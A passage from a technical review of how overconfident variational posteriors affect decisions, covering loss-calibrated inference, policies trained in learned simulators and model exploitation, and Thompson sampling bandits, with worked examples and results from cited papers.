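p̃ₐ(θ) = p(θ) u(a, θ) / E_p[ u(a, θ) ]

so the bound is exact when q equals p̃ₐ. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits q to p̃ₐ for the current action a, and then picks the action with the highest average of log u under the new q. It stops when the action no longer changes, which in their experiments usually took fewer than five rounds.

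Payoffs can be negative, so the user first adds a constant to all of them. Under an exact posterior, this doesn't change the best action. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) shows that it does change the fit. The calibration is strongest when the constant makes the worst payoff zero. As the constant grows, the ratios between payoffs approach one and the method approaches ordinary variational inference.

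When losses have no upper limit, there is no worst payoff to set to zero, so Kuśmierczyk and colleagues choose the constant from a high percentile of the losses under an ordinary variational fit. If that fit leaves out the disaster, the percentile may not reflect it either.

### The two peaks under loss calibration

The risky action can be used for a simple test of this method. The calculation is invented for illustration, not taken from the papers on loss calibration. Adding 20 to every payoff makes the worst one zero, which gives the strongest calibration. The risky action now has a payoff of 21 or 0, and the safe action always has a payoff of 20. Exponentiating the bounds makes them comparable with expected payoffs.

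| Action | Exact expected payoff | Best bound, one-peak q | Best bound, two-peak q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Safe | 20 | 18 | 20 |

With a one-peak q, the bounds are log 18.9 for the risky action and log 18 for the safe one, so the planner still chooses the risky action. The bound for the risky action is exact because its payoff in the disaster is zero, which removes the second peak from its utility-weighted posterior and lets q match it perfectly. The safe action has the same payoff everywhere, so its weighted posterior is just the ordinary posterior with both peaks. A one-peak q can't match both peaks, so the bound is the usual 0.105 nats too low. That gap is larger than the safe action's real advantage of about 0.057 nats (log 20 − log 18.9).

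Adding a larger constant doesn't help. Because q has only one peak, the planner compares the two actions only under ordinary conditions, where the risky one is always better by 1.

A two-peak q corrects the decision only if the planner computes the best bound for each action and compares these bounds. The alternating algorithm may never make this comparison. If it starts from the risky action, it fits q to a posterior without the disaster, finds that the risky action has the higher average log payoff (log 21 against log 20), and stops. If it starts from the safe action, it fits both peaks. The risky action then has an average log payoff of minus infinity, so the algorithm keeps the safe one.

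Morais and Pillow found a similar failure in their version of the reactor problem. They fitted Gaussians to a two-peaked posterior using variational inference, expectation propagation (EP), and loss-calibrated versions of both. EP approximates each observation's contribution in turn by matching means and variances, which is an approximate way to minimize forward KL. Only loss-calibrated EP led to a shutdown. Loss-calibrated variational inference left the reactor running, as did both ordinary methods.

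### Measured gains

The measured gains from loss calibration are mostly small. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated classification problems with 15 training points each, scoring each method's shortfall from 0 for the best possible decisions to 1 for the worst. Compared with the Laplace approximation, calibration reduced the shortfall by at most about a quarter, from 0.0088 to 0.0065, and in some settings increased it. In the setting closest to a rare disaster, the loss from a missed positive was 20 times the loss from a false alarm. There, calibration reduced the shortfall on inputs like the training data only from 0.1891 to 0.1890, while ordinary EP, a different approximation, achieved 0.0033.

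Morais and Pillow repeated the experiment with variational inference and EP and found no significant gain from calibrating either. The choice of method mattered far more. With the most unequal costs and a moderate shift in the test inputs, the shortfall was 0.152 for variational inference and about 0.001 for EP, with or without calibration. These simulated posteriors do not have widely separated peaks, so EP's advantage may not carry over to the two-peak example.

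Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the method from a short list of options to continuous decisions. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1% on the eight-schools data and by 1–4% when predicting how often 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm listened to each of 100 artists, though ordinary variational inference ran about ten times faster. In the eight-schools example, calibration made the variances slightly smaller, so the improvement did not require a less confident q.

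The clearest gains come from Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm uses a model of past results to choose each new experiment. In *Approximation-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, Maus, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a Gaussian process that summarises thousands of results with a limited number of reference points. Fitting with the ordinary ELBO uses these points to describe all the data, including regions not worth exploring further. The paper instead maximises the ELBO plus the average log utility of the next experiment, alternating between choosing the experiment and fitting the model.

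The comparison covered eight tasks, with 20 runs of each, including landing a simulated spacecraft, steering a rover around obstacles and designing molecules. The calibrated method almost always found better solutions than the standard one, and often matched it with only a small fraction of the experiments. The calibrated method takes more computation because it first runs the standard fit and then refines it.

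We can infer little about rare disasters from this success. One of the two utilities that Maus and colleagues use is the amount by which a new result beats the best so far. A result that falls short counts as roughly zero whether it is slightly worse or catastrophic, so the calibration directs q towards possible improvements rather than possible harm. That is reasonable when a failed experiment uses up only one trial.

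Calibration can also be done after fitting. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, adjust approximate predictions from any inference method to favour high-utility decisions. If q lacks the disaster peak, the adjustment presumably has no information about the disaster.

### Why a utility-weighted q is not a belief

After calibration, q approximates the posterior multiplied by the payoff of one particular action. It therefore gives too little weight to the outcomes in which that action does badly. With the worst payoff set to zero, the weighted posterior for the risky action gives the disaster no probability at all, even if q has room for both peaks. If the user adds 40 to the payoffs instead of 20, the action pays 41 or 20, and the weighted probability of disaster is

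(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 41) ≈ 5.1%

The true figure is 10%. A planner that compared 5.1% with a limit on acceptable risk would be using a number already lowered by its own preference for good outcomes.

The error grows if the planner treats the weighted q as its prior for the next decision and weights it again, because each round multiplies the odds of disaster by 20/41. After five rounds without new data, the probability of disaster falls from 10% to 0.3%. The planner also cannot use one weighted q to forecast the payoffs of several actions, because each action has its own weighted posterior.

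Morais and Pillow's method avoids this problem because it stores the utility as a separate factor. Dividing that factor out leaves an ordinary approximation to the posterior, which their algorithm uses to choose actions. A planner that uses the variational form of calibration must fit a second, unweighted q for its forecasts, risk limits and later updates.

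## Policies trained inside a learned simulator

A canoeist or a turbine controller makes many decisions in a row, and each action changes the situation for the next. Such an agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might meet. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns from data how actions change the state, then uses that model as a simulator to develop the policy. Trying out a policy there takes only computing time. But any error in the model recurs at every simulated step, and the program can end up with a policy that works only because of the error.

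### Searching for a policy by simulation

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a method of this kind for industrial machines, whose operators restrict experiments to avoid damage. The program receives a fixed batch of records from a running system. Each record contains a state, the action taken and the state that followed. The program then works in five steps:

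1. Fit a variational posterior q over the weights of a neural network that predicts the change in state from the current state and action.
2. Draw several complete sets of weights from q. Each set is one version of how the machine might behave.
3. Take a starting state from the records and simulate T steps with each set of weights. At every step the policy picks an action, the network predicts the change, and the program adds random noise. One such simulated sequence is a rollout.
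4. Add up the costs along each rollout and average the totals.
5. Calculate how this average would change with each parameter of the policy, adjust the parameters to lower it, and return to step 2.

The average in step 4 estimates the expected cost under q, so the planner is risk-neutral. An overconfident q makes the sets of weights in step 2 too similar. A policy may fail under dynamics that are quite plausible under the exact posterior, but if no draw contains those dynamics, the failure adds nothing to the average and step 5 does not correct it.

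Risk neutrality gives little protection against an overconfident q here, even if q has the right mean, because the result of a long rollout is rarely linear in the unknowns. The simulator uses the same weights at every step, so the final state depends on their products and powers.

### Why long rollouts amplify the error

An invented example with one unknown shows how quickly this can grow. An object starts at distance 1 from its target. Each push moves it by b times the size of the push, where b is unknown, and the policy always pushes towards the target by a fraction k of the remaining distance. Every step then multiplies the distance by 1 − bk. If the cost is the squared distance after T steps, the expected cost is

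E[ (1 − bk)²ᵀ ]

Suppose the exact posterior for b is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.5, and q has the same mean but variance 0.05. Doing nothing incurs a loss of 1.

| Steps | Best k | Best expected cost | k chosen under q | Cost expected under q | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.0002 | 17 |

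With a single step, the overconfident planner does somewhat worse than it could but better than doing nothing. With five steps, it predicts almost no cost but does 17 times worse than doing nothing. The exact posterior gives an 8% chance that b is negative, in which case every push moves the object further away, and a 6% chance that b is so large that each of the planner's pushes overshoots by more than the distance it was meant to correct. In both cases, the error grows with each step. A planner using the exact posterior therefore pushes more gently as the horizon lengthens. The overconfident planner hardly changes its policy because both cases are so improbable under q.

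How often the program draws b also matters. Depeweg and colleagues draw the weights once and keep them for the whole rollout, which is right for an unknown that does not change. If the program drew a new b at every step, high and low values would partly cancel. Even with the exact posterior, it would then choose k = 0.67 for five steps, with a predicted cost of 0.004 and an actual cost of 2.3. Redrawing b can therefore make a simulator overconfident about long-run results even when its posterior is correct.

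### Correlated latent variables

Riquelme, Johnson and Hoffman (2018), in *Failure Modes of Variational Inference for Decision Making*, study the use of mean-field models as simulators. They show that naive mean-field inference at test time can lead to poor decisions in basic quadratic control problems, because it ignores relevant correlations between latent variables (unobserved quantities the model infers). They find even greater regret in a more complex nonlinear problem with asymmetric costs, where errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other.

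A small calculation, again invented, shows how a quadratic cost can depend on a correlation. A ship is off course by θ₁, and a rudder setting a corrects this by θ₂a, so the cost is (θ₁ − θ₂a)². The setting with the lowest expected cost is

a = E[θ₁θ₂] / E[θ₂²]

and the numerator equals the product of the two means plus their covariance. Suppose both unknowns have mean 1 and variance 1 under the exact posterior, and a correlation of −0.9. The rudder then tends to be weakest when the ship is furthest off course. The best setting is 0.05, which is close to leaving the rudder alone, and its expected cost is just under 2.

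The mean-field posterior has the right means, but it sets the covariance to zero and reduces each variance to 0.19. The planner chooses a setting of 0.84 and predicts an expected cost of 0.35, but the true expected cost is 3.2. If the correlation were +0.9, the planner would choose the same setting and lose very little, because the best setting would be 0.95. As with the two bets, the loss depends on whether the action lies along the direction whose uncertainty the approximation understates.

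Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues warn more generally, in *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, that treating the variational distribution as the posterior biases estimates of expected risk.

### One family, three divergences

Depeweg and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the divergence on a policy. They kept the same factorised Gaussian family throughout and compared α = 10⁻⁶, their setting for variational Bayes, which minimises reverse KL, with α = 0.5 and α = 1. Their method minimises a separate divergence for each observation's contribution to the posterior, so α = 1 only approximates forward KL over the whole posterior.

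Their main test is the Wet-Chicken benchmark. A canoeist paddles on a stretch of river, 5 units long and 5 wide, that ends in a waterfall. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the waterfall, so the canoeist wants to get close, but going over means starting again at the top. The water is turbulent with no drift along one bank, and drifts strongly towards the waterfall with little turbulence along the other. The models learned from 2,500 random moves.

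The baselines included a Gaussian process and an ordinary neural network without uncertainty about its weights. Another planner searched for actions using the true dynamics, to estimate the best achievable score. The table shows average rewards over five runs with their standard errors; higher rewards are better.

| Task | Simulated steps | Ordinary network | Variational Bayes | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Gaussian process | True dynamics |
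|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-Chicken | 5 | −2.71 ± 0.09 | −2.67 ± 0.10 | −2.37 ± 0.01 | −2.42 ± 0.01 | −3.05 ± 0.06 | −2.34 |
| Gas turbine | 20 | −0.65 ± 0.14 | −0.45 ± 0.02 | −0.41 ± 0.03 | −0.55 ± 0.08 | −0.64 ± 0.18 | – |
| Industrial benchmark | 75 | −183.5 ± 4.1 | −180.2 ± 0.6 | −174.2 ± 1.1 | −171.1 ± 2.1 | −285.2 ± 20.5 | −145.5 |

On the river, the policy trained with α = 0.5 performs almost as well as a planner given the true dynamics, while the variational Bayes policy does little better than the ordinary network's. The α = 0.5 and variational Bayes models had the same mean squared prediction error, 1.347. The ordinary network had the lowest error of all, 1.289, but produced one of the worst policies. Squared error measures only how accurate the average predicted position is. Near the waterfall, the canoe's next position is either close to the edge or back at the start,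 and a model can predict the average of these correctly while giving the wrong probability of going over.

Test log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted distribution, separated the models better. It was −1.14 for variational Bayes and −1.06 for α = 0.5, and α = 0.5 also had the highest value on the other two tasks. But it did not always predict how the policies ranked. On the turbine, variational Bayes and α = 1 had almost identical log-likelihoods, but their policies scored −0.45 and −0.55.

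For the turbine task, Depeweg and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on 40,000 sensor readings from a real gas turbine to simulate it. They then hid some of the network's inputs from the models being tested and evaluated the policies on the simulated turbine. The industrial benchmark is a simulator with 27 hidden state variables, and the agent observes only five quantities. α = 1 scored highest on the industrial benchmark but below variational Bayes on the turbine task.

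Five runs are enough to make some of these differences credible. Variational Bayes and α = 0.5 differ by about three standard errors on the river, and variational Bayes and α = 1 differ by about four on the industrial benchmark. On the turbine, every difference among the three values of α is below two standard errors, so the change of order there may be due to chance. Across all fifteen runs, α = 0.5 ranked best, followed by α = 1 and then variational Bayes.

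These results don't show that overconfidence about the weights caused the worse policies. Each model also has a random input that represents unmeasured influences, such as a gust of wind, and α affects both how the model learns this randomness and how uncertain it is about its weights. In a separate test on data with two peaks, Depeweg and colleagues fixed the distribution of the random input at its prior. Variational Bayes then predicted a single peak, while α = 0.5 and α = 1 captured both. On the river, variational Bayes may therefore have misjudged how the water behaves rather than how well the data determine the weights. None of the policy comparisons includes an exact posterior that could settle the question.

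The experiments also do not support the idea that reverse KL does more harm over longer horizons. Variational Bayes did 13% worse than the best-scoring α on the river, 10% worse on the turbine and 5% worse on the industrial benchmark, although the number of simulated steps rose from 5 to 75 across these tasks. The tasks differ in so many other ways that this trend is little evidence about the effect of the horizon itself.

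Too much uncertainty may also harm a policy. Depeweg and colleagues believe the Gaussian process did so badly on the industrial benchmark because its predictive uncertainty became very large over 75 steps, and they suggest that tighter confidence bands are key to learning good policies. But the Gaussian process also had the largest squared error on this task, so its wide bands may not be the only reason it did badly.

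### Penalising uncertainty about the model

The planner in these experiments minimised the expected cost alone. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, add a penalty that separates ignorance about the model from noise in the system. If W stands for the weights and cₜ for the cost at step t, the variance of the cost splits into two parts:

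Var(cₜ) = Var_q( E[cₜ | W] ) + E_q( Var[cₜ | W] )

The variance of the averages, called epistemic uncertainty, would disappear if the weights were known. The average of the variances, called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain. The program estimates both by drawing several sets of weights and running several rollouts with each. It then adds to the expected cost, for every step,

√( β² × epistemic variance + γ² × aleatoric variance )

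so that an engineer can choose separately how strongly the policy should avoid unfamiliar states (β) and noisy ones (γ).

They tested the penalty on data from a controller that varied its actions only a little, which left large parts of the state space unexplored. On the industrial benchmark, the policy trained without any penalty had high costs, and the gap between its simulated and actual costs widened after about step 20. With β = 4 and γ = 0, simulated and actual costs were similar, and the actual cost was lower than without the penalty. Higher values of β narrowed the gap more but increased the average cost. On a wind turbine simulator, a strong penalty on noise gave the best results, probably because turbulence strongly affects costs there.

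A cruder penalty, based on each simulated state's distance from the nearest training data, produced a similar pattern on the industrial benchmark but a worse trade-off. Part of the benefit therefore comes from staying close to the data, which does not require a posterior.

The argument for the β penalty depends on q being right. Depeweg and colleagues define model bias as the squared difference between the true expected cost and the expected cost under q, summed over all steps. The true weights are unknown, so they assume the weights are drawn from q. The expected bias then equals the epistemic variance. If q is overconfident, the assumption fails and the penalty is too small in the cases that need it.

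The pushing example shows how little a penalty may help. With five steps, the overconfident q, and β = 4, the planner reduces k only from 0.94 to 0.92, and the true expected cost falls from 17 to about 14. The penalty is four times the standard deviation of the cost, which is only 0.006 under q.

Depeweg and colleagues fitted q with α = 1 because, on their test problems, the resulting split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty resembled that from HMC, the sampling method they treated as the standard. The splits at lower values of α, including variational Bayes, did not resemble HMC's. Their success with the penalty is therefore not evidence that it would work with a posterior fitted by reverse KL.

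### Planning perfectly in a wrong model

A planner can also compute the best policy for one sampled model at a time. Posterior sampling does this by applying Thompson sampling to whole episodes, drawing one model at the start of each. If the posterior is exact, the agent uses each policy with the probability that it is the best one.

Wang, Chen and Murphy (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that the same procedure can perform poorly when the posterior is approximate. Their first example has two possible models, M₁ and M₂, each with one optimal policy, π₁ and π₂ respectively. The text gives the models probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but the matrix reverses them. The rest of the calculation uses the matrix's values, so π₁ is optimal with probability 2/3.

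The approximation in the example gives all its probability to M₂. An agent that plans optimally in every sampled model therefore always chooses π₂. The KL divergence from its distribution over policies to the exact one is log 3, or about 1.1 nats. (With the probabilities in the text, the divergence would be about 0.4 nats.) If the agent chose π₁ two-thirds of the time even after drawing M₂, the divergence would be zero. So randomness in the policy can compensate for a model belief that is too narrow, although setting that randomness correctly in this example requires the exact posterior.

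Suppose a planner has to commit to one of two policies, each with a payoff of 1 in the model it suits and 0 in the other. Under the exact probabilities, the expected payoff is 2/3 for always choosing π₁, 5/9 for choosing each policy with its exact probability, and 1/3 for always choosing π₂. Choosing at random in this way is therefore better than always choosing the worse policy, but not as good as always choosing the better one. The divergence between distributions over policies also does not account for how much the policies differ in payoff, so it can be large when the choice between them hardly matters.

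In practice, Wang and colleagues make the policy depend on the real data as well as on the sampled model. Each training example comes from real experience with probability r and from a simulated rollout otherwise. They prove that the best r is never worse than r = 0, where the policy trains only on simulated rollouts, as measured by the divergence from the exact distribution over policies. This guarantee is weak because r = 0 is one of the options and the proof doesn't identify the best one.

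They compared several values of r on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and receives a reward only when it succeeds. Cumulative regret was lowest at about 0.4 or 0.5 and highest at 0. Real transitions record what actually happened, whatever the model predicts, so they can counteract errors that a policy would otherwise exploit, but only for actions that have been tried. The agents in these experiments kept collecting new data, which an agent working from a fixed batch cannot do.

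The full method outperformed earlier model-based methods on seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. On one of them, a hopping robot, it needed about 40,000 steps to reach a reward that a standard method, MBPO, reached after about 150,000. These results are for deep ensembles, which Wang and colleagues train by maximum likelihood. They show that mixing in real data can help when beliefs about the model are approximate, but they don't measure how much it would help a mean-field posterior.

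### Exploitation of learned dynamics

In model exploitation, a policy scores well in a learned simulator by relying on the simulator's errors. *RENEW* (2026) calls this the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning and notes that programs typically fit the dynamics by maximum likelihood, which yields a single parameter estimate. A planner that uses only this estimate ignores parameter uncertainty, as if its posterior had shrunk to a point.

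*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a sufficiently good model can rule out the problem. It compares two fixed transition models, with no posterior over them, and defines them as exploitable if some policy has a higher value than another under the first model but a lower value under the second. The paper proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable. If the available policies include every small variation of some policy that gives each action a positive probability, then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not help.

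The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value under the learned model and lowers it under the true one, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. Avoiding such pairs requires the direction of steepest improvement to be the same under both models wherever both have one. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if these directions agree in even a small region, the two models must rank all policies the same way.

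Many of these reversals could be trivial, so the paper also considers only those in which both models see a difference of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state, over all states and actions. No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon (roughly the number of future steps that count) is at most

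H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1, the largest reward available in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 0.01 is safe for 11 steps. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.001, extends this only to about 33 steps. The bound is tight, so any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one problem with that error.

These results apply only partly to overconfident beliefs. A planner with an exact posterior has zero expected disappointment, but it will still sometimes rank two policies in the wrong order because it does not know the true dynamics. A reversal therefore does not show that a planner has misjudged its uncertainty. Also, δ covers every state and action, including those far from the data, where a planner is least able to estimate it.

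Some planners deal with this by avoiding uncertain regions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that adds absorbing states, which a simulated trajectory can't leave, at transitions with high uncertainty. Like the β penalty, this method works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong.

Exploitation is also not inevitable in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans inside a learned model by adjusting a sequence of actions to maximise the predicted return. On a task in which a two-jointed pendulum must swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly across three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon was probably the reason, and that replanning at every step may also have helped. It adds that an ensemble of models could reduce exploitation further. The comparison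 covers only this task, and the paper says that its models of other environments might be less accurate.

Both explanations fit the example of the pushes. With one step, the overconfident planner's true expected cost was 0.46 instead of 17. If the planner can also observe the result of each push before choosing the next, it learns about b and can change its policy. But it learns more slowly if it uses an overconfident posterior as the prior for the next update. For example, if the first push gives a measurement of b with a noise variance of 0.1, the exact posterior mean moves 83% of the way to the measured value, but the mean under q moves only 33%. Replanning also comes too late if the first action does damage that later ones cannot repair.

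## Bandit agents that sample from their beliefs

A bandit agent gathers data through its own actions, so an overconfident posterior can keep it repeating an inferior action without collecting the data that would correct the mistake. The agent then experiments too little, whereas the cautious planners in the earlier examples took too much risk because q understated it.

### Regret and Thompson sampling

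In a bandit problem, an agent picks one of k actions on each of T rounds and receives a random reward. The actions are called arms because the problem is named after slot machines. Arm i has a fixed mean reward mᵢ, which the agent does not know. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees features of the situation, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and the best arm depends on them.

Regret is the reward that the agent loses, on average, by not always picking the best arm:

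Regret(T) = Σₜ ( m* − E[ m(aₜ) ] )

Here m* is the highest mean and m(aₜ) is the mean of the arm picked on round t. An agent that picks a worse arm at a constant rate has linear regret, which grows in proportion to T. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Bayesian regret is the average regret over true means drawn from the prior.

In a bandit problem, Thompson sampling draws once from the posterior and picks the arm with the highest mean in that draw. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) gives the standard bound on its Bayesian regret over T rounds with k arms, σ√(2k ln k · T), where σ measures the spread of the rewards, so quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles the bound.

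*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) shows where the argument for exact sampling breaks down under an approximation. Write m̂ for the drawn means. The loss on one round is

m* − m(aₜ) = [ m* − m̂(aₜ) ] + [ m̂(aₜ) − m(aₜ) ]

The first bracket is the highest true mean minus the highest drawn mean. Under an exact posterior the two have the same distribution, so the bracket averages zero. The remaining error is about the arm the agent tries, and trying that arm reduces it. If q is too narrow, the highest drawn mean is too low on average, so the first bracket averages above zero, and further trials of the same arm need not reduce it.

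### Two arms and a misleading prior

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) illustrates this with two arms whose true mean rewards are 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior favours the wrong arm, with a mean of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2. Its standard deviation is 0.5 for each arm.

They compare exact Thompson sampling with two distorted versions. One shrinks every posterior standard deviation to 0.3 of its exact value, and the other multiplies it by 4.5. Both keep the exact mean. On the first round, the drawn mean of arm 1 exceeds that of arm 2 with probability

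Φ( −0.8 / (0.5√2) ) ≈ 13%

under the exact posterior, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With the shrunken standard deviations, the probability is about 0.008%.

The agent then learns that the mean of arm 2 is 0.5, which is worse than it expected. Its chance of trying arm 1 rises to 21% per round under exact sampling but only to 0.4% under the narrow version. The exact agent would take about 5 rounds on average to first try arm 1, and the narrow agent about 260. The narrow agent would have about a two in three chance of going another hundred rounds without trying it.

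A single trial can correct the mistake. If arm 1 gives a reward of 0.6 the first time, its posterior mean jumps from 0.1 to 0.53, and the narrow agent then picks it 71% of the time. But if the first reward is 0.4, which is only one standard deviation below average, the chance of a second trial falls to about 0.6%, compared with 22% under the exact posterior.

The wide version has the opposite problem. It tries arm 1 on 40% of first rounds, which helps here. But after 50 typical trials of each arm, it still picks the worse arm 29% of the time, compared with less than 1% for exact sampling.

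Phan and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times, for 100 rounds each time. Both distorted versions had higher average regret than exact sampling. The maximum possible regret was 10, from picking arm 2 every time, and the narrow agent picked arm 2 in most rounds. At the end, the exact posterior given the narrow agent's data still put appreciable probability on each arm being best, whereas the data collected by the other two agents clearly favored arm 1.

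### What a small divergence does not guarantee

Phan and colleagues prove that a close posterior fit, with an alpha-divergence below a small constant on every round, is not enough to prevent such failures.

Their theorem on too much exploration covers α > 0. Let q be the exact posterior with its density divided by some r > 1 wherever arm 1 is better, and scaled up elsewhere so that the total is one. If arm 1 really is better, an agent sampling from q still picks arm 2 on at least a fraction 1 − 1/r of rounds, however much data it has. At α = 1, which is forward KL, the divergence is at most log r. With a divergence of 0.01 nats, the agent can therefore pick the wrong arm about 1% of the time forever. The regret is linear, although with a gap of 0.1 between the arms it is only 0.001 per round.

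Too little exploration can occur for any α < 1, including reverse KL. Suppose arm 2 is a farm's usual fertiliser and arm 1 is the same fertiliser with an added mineral. The effect of the mineral is independent of how good the fertiliser is, so repeating arm 2 teaches the agent nothing about which arm is better. Now let q be the exact posterior with every case in which the mineral helps cut out. An agent using q never tries the mineral. If the exact probability that the mineral helps is 10%, the reverse KL is

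log(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.105

which is also what it cost to drop the disaster from the two-peak posterior. The probability stays at 10% because no relevant data arrive, so the divergence never grows. If the mineral does help, the agent loses the full benefit on every round.

For α ≤ 0, forced exploration solves this problem. On round t, the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ, and otherwise samples from q. The probabilities must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with pₜ = 1/t. Phan and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear for any finite bound on the divergence, under standard assumptions about the prior and rewards. The agent tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior concentrates on the best one. Reverse KL heavily penalises mass where the exact posterior has little, so q must concentrate on the best arm too.

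It may follow slowly, since the theorem gives no rate. With two arms and a divergence of up to 2 nats, q can pick the worse arm half the time until the exact posterior probability that this arm is best falls below about 0.5%. That probability would have to fall to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee that q picks the arm at most 10% of the time.

Forced exploration can't fix the approximation with α > 0, because the exact posterior already favors the right arm. The agent has the data but samples from a distribution that doesn't fully reflect them. Reverse KL therefore has a better guarantee than forward KL for a bandit agent that can tolerate random trials, even though forward KL was the safer choice for the common bet.

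All of these failures use approximations constructed for the proof. They show that a small divergence does not guarantee low regret, but they do not show that variational inference must fail. In the fertiliser example, an agent using a mean-field Gaussian would explore too much. The two means are positively correlated, and the agent's choice depends on the difference between them. As with the hedged bet, the mean-field fit overstates the variance of that difference, here by a factor of between one and two. If the means were negatively correlated, the fit would understate the variance.

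### Fifty arms

Phan and colleagues also tested an actual mean-field fit on a 50-armed bandit over 3,000 rounds. They drew the arms' true means from a correlated Gaussian prior and set the reward noise variance to 1.

The simulation's prior makes mean-field inference severely overconfident. Its covariance is A′A/50, where A is a 50 × 50 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each arm's mean then has a variance of about 1/3, but the other 49 means almost determine it, so its mean-field variance averages only about 1/600. For two typical arms, q understates the variance of the difference by a factor of about 50. The simulation is therefore more demanding than a typical case.

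Over 1,000 repetitions, forced exploration at a rate of 50/t lowered the mean-field agent's regret. This meant about 254 random picks in 3,000 rounds, or about five per arm.

The extra regret might arise because a bad q leads the agent to pick poor arms even when the data are good, or because it leads the agent to collect data that would mislead any agent. To separate these causes, they then let one method choose the arms that counted towards regret while another collected the data.

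| Picks the arms that count | Collects the data | Result for mean-field inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | Exact sampling | Much lower regret than mean-field alone |
| Exact sampling | Mean-field | About the same regret as mean-field alone |

So the harm came mainly from missing data. The mean-field agent chose well when it was given good data, and even exact sampling led to poor choices when it used the data that the mean-field agent had collected. In the two-arm example, by contrast, the agent with the over-wide posterior collected data as good as the exact sampler's but chose poorly whichever agent's data it used, so forced exploration did not help it.

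### Guarantees for linear bandits

Later work found conditions under which an approximate posterior does not change the rate at which regret grows. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study problems in which each arm is a vector x with mean reward x·θ, where θ contains d unknown coefficients. They require two alpha-divergences between the exact posterior and the approximate posterior q, one with α above 1 and the other with α below 0, to stay below a constant ε on every round, where ε can be any finite number.

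Thompson sampling then keeps its usual regret bound, which grows as d^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors. The divergence with α > 1 becomes large if q gives almost no probability to values that the exact posterior considers plausible, so bounding it preserves some exploration. The divergence with α < 0 becomes large if q keeps probability on values that the data have ruled out. Bounding both divergences excludes both constructions that Phan and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues prove that bounding a single divergence with α > 0 can still leave regret linear.

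The constants in the bound get worse when the posterior is approximate. One of them is 1/κ, where κ is the smallest probability, over all directions, that a draw is optimistic by a set amount. For an exact Gaussian posterior, 1/κ is about 6. With α = 2 and ε = 1, it rises to about 119 in the theorem's bound, and the main term grows almost in proportion. This is a worst case, and an approximate agent may do much better.

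Whether a mean-field fit meets the two conditions depends on the data that the agent collects. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the divergence with α > 1 is infinite if q's variance in some direction is less than (α − 1)/α of the exact variance. If q understates a variance tenfold, α must be below 1.11 to keep the divergence finite. The guarantee allows such an α but requires it to stay fixed for the whole run. An agent that keeps choosing the same mixture of inputs resembles the regression with an off-data direction, where the understatement grows without limit as data accumulate. No fixed α above 1 would then work, so the guarantee may fail for an agent that is stuck in this way.

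The problem could hardly arise in their experiments, which used 5, 10 or 20 coefficients, up to 1,000 rounds, and a diagonal matrix to approximate the posterior. The approximate and exact agents had similar regret curves. But each round offered ten arms with random features that varied equally in every direction, so the data produced few correlations that a diagonal matrix would omit.

### Neural networks as bandit agents

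*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), the best-known comparison of approximate posteriors in bandits, is older than these theorems. It tested dozens of variants of Thompson sampling on contextual bandits made from real data sets, with 50 trials of each. The table shows mean ranks by regret for the versions of each method, where lower is better.

| Method | Mean rank |
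|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9–18.1 |
| Linear model, diagonal fitted by reverse KL | 14.3–17.7 |
| Linear model, diagonal fitted by forward KL | 27.9–33.1 |
| Neural network, exact Bayesian regression on its last layer | 17.4–22.4 |
| Neural network, best estimate plus occasional random actions | 23.2–24.4 |
| Neural network, best estimate only | 28.7–30.7 |
| Neural network, mean-field variational | 34.4–39.8 |
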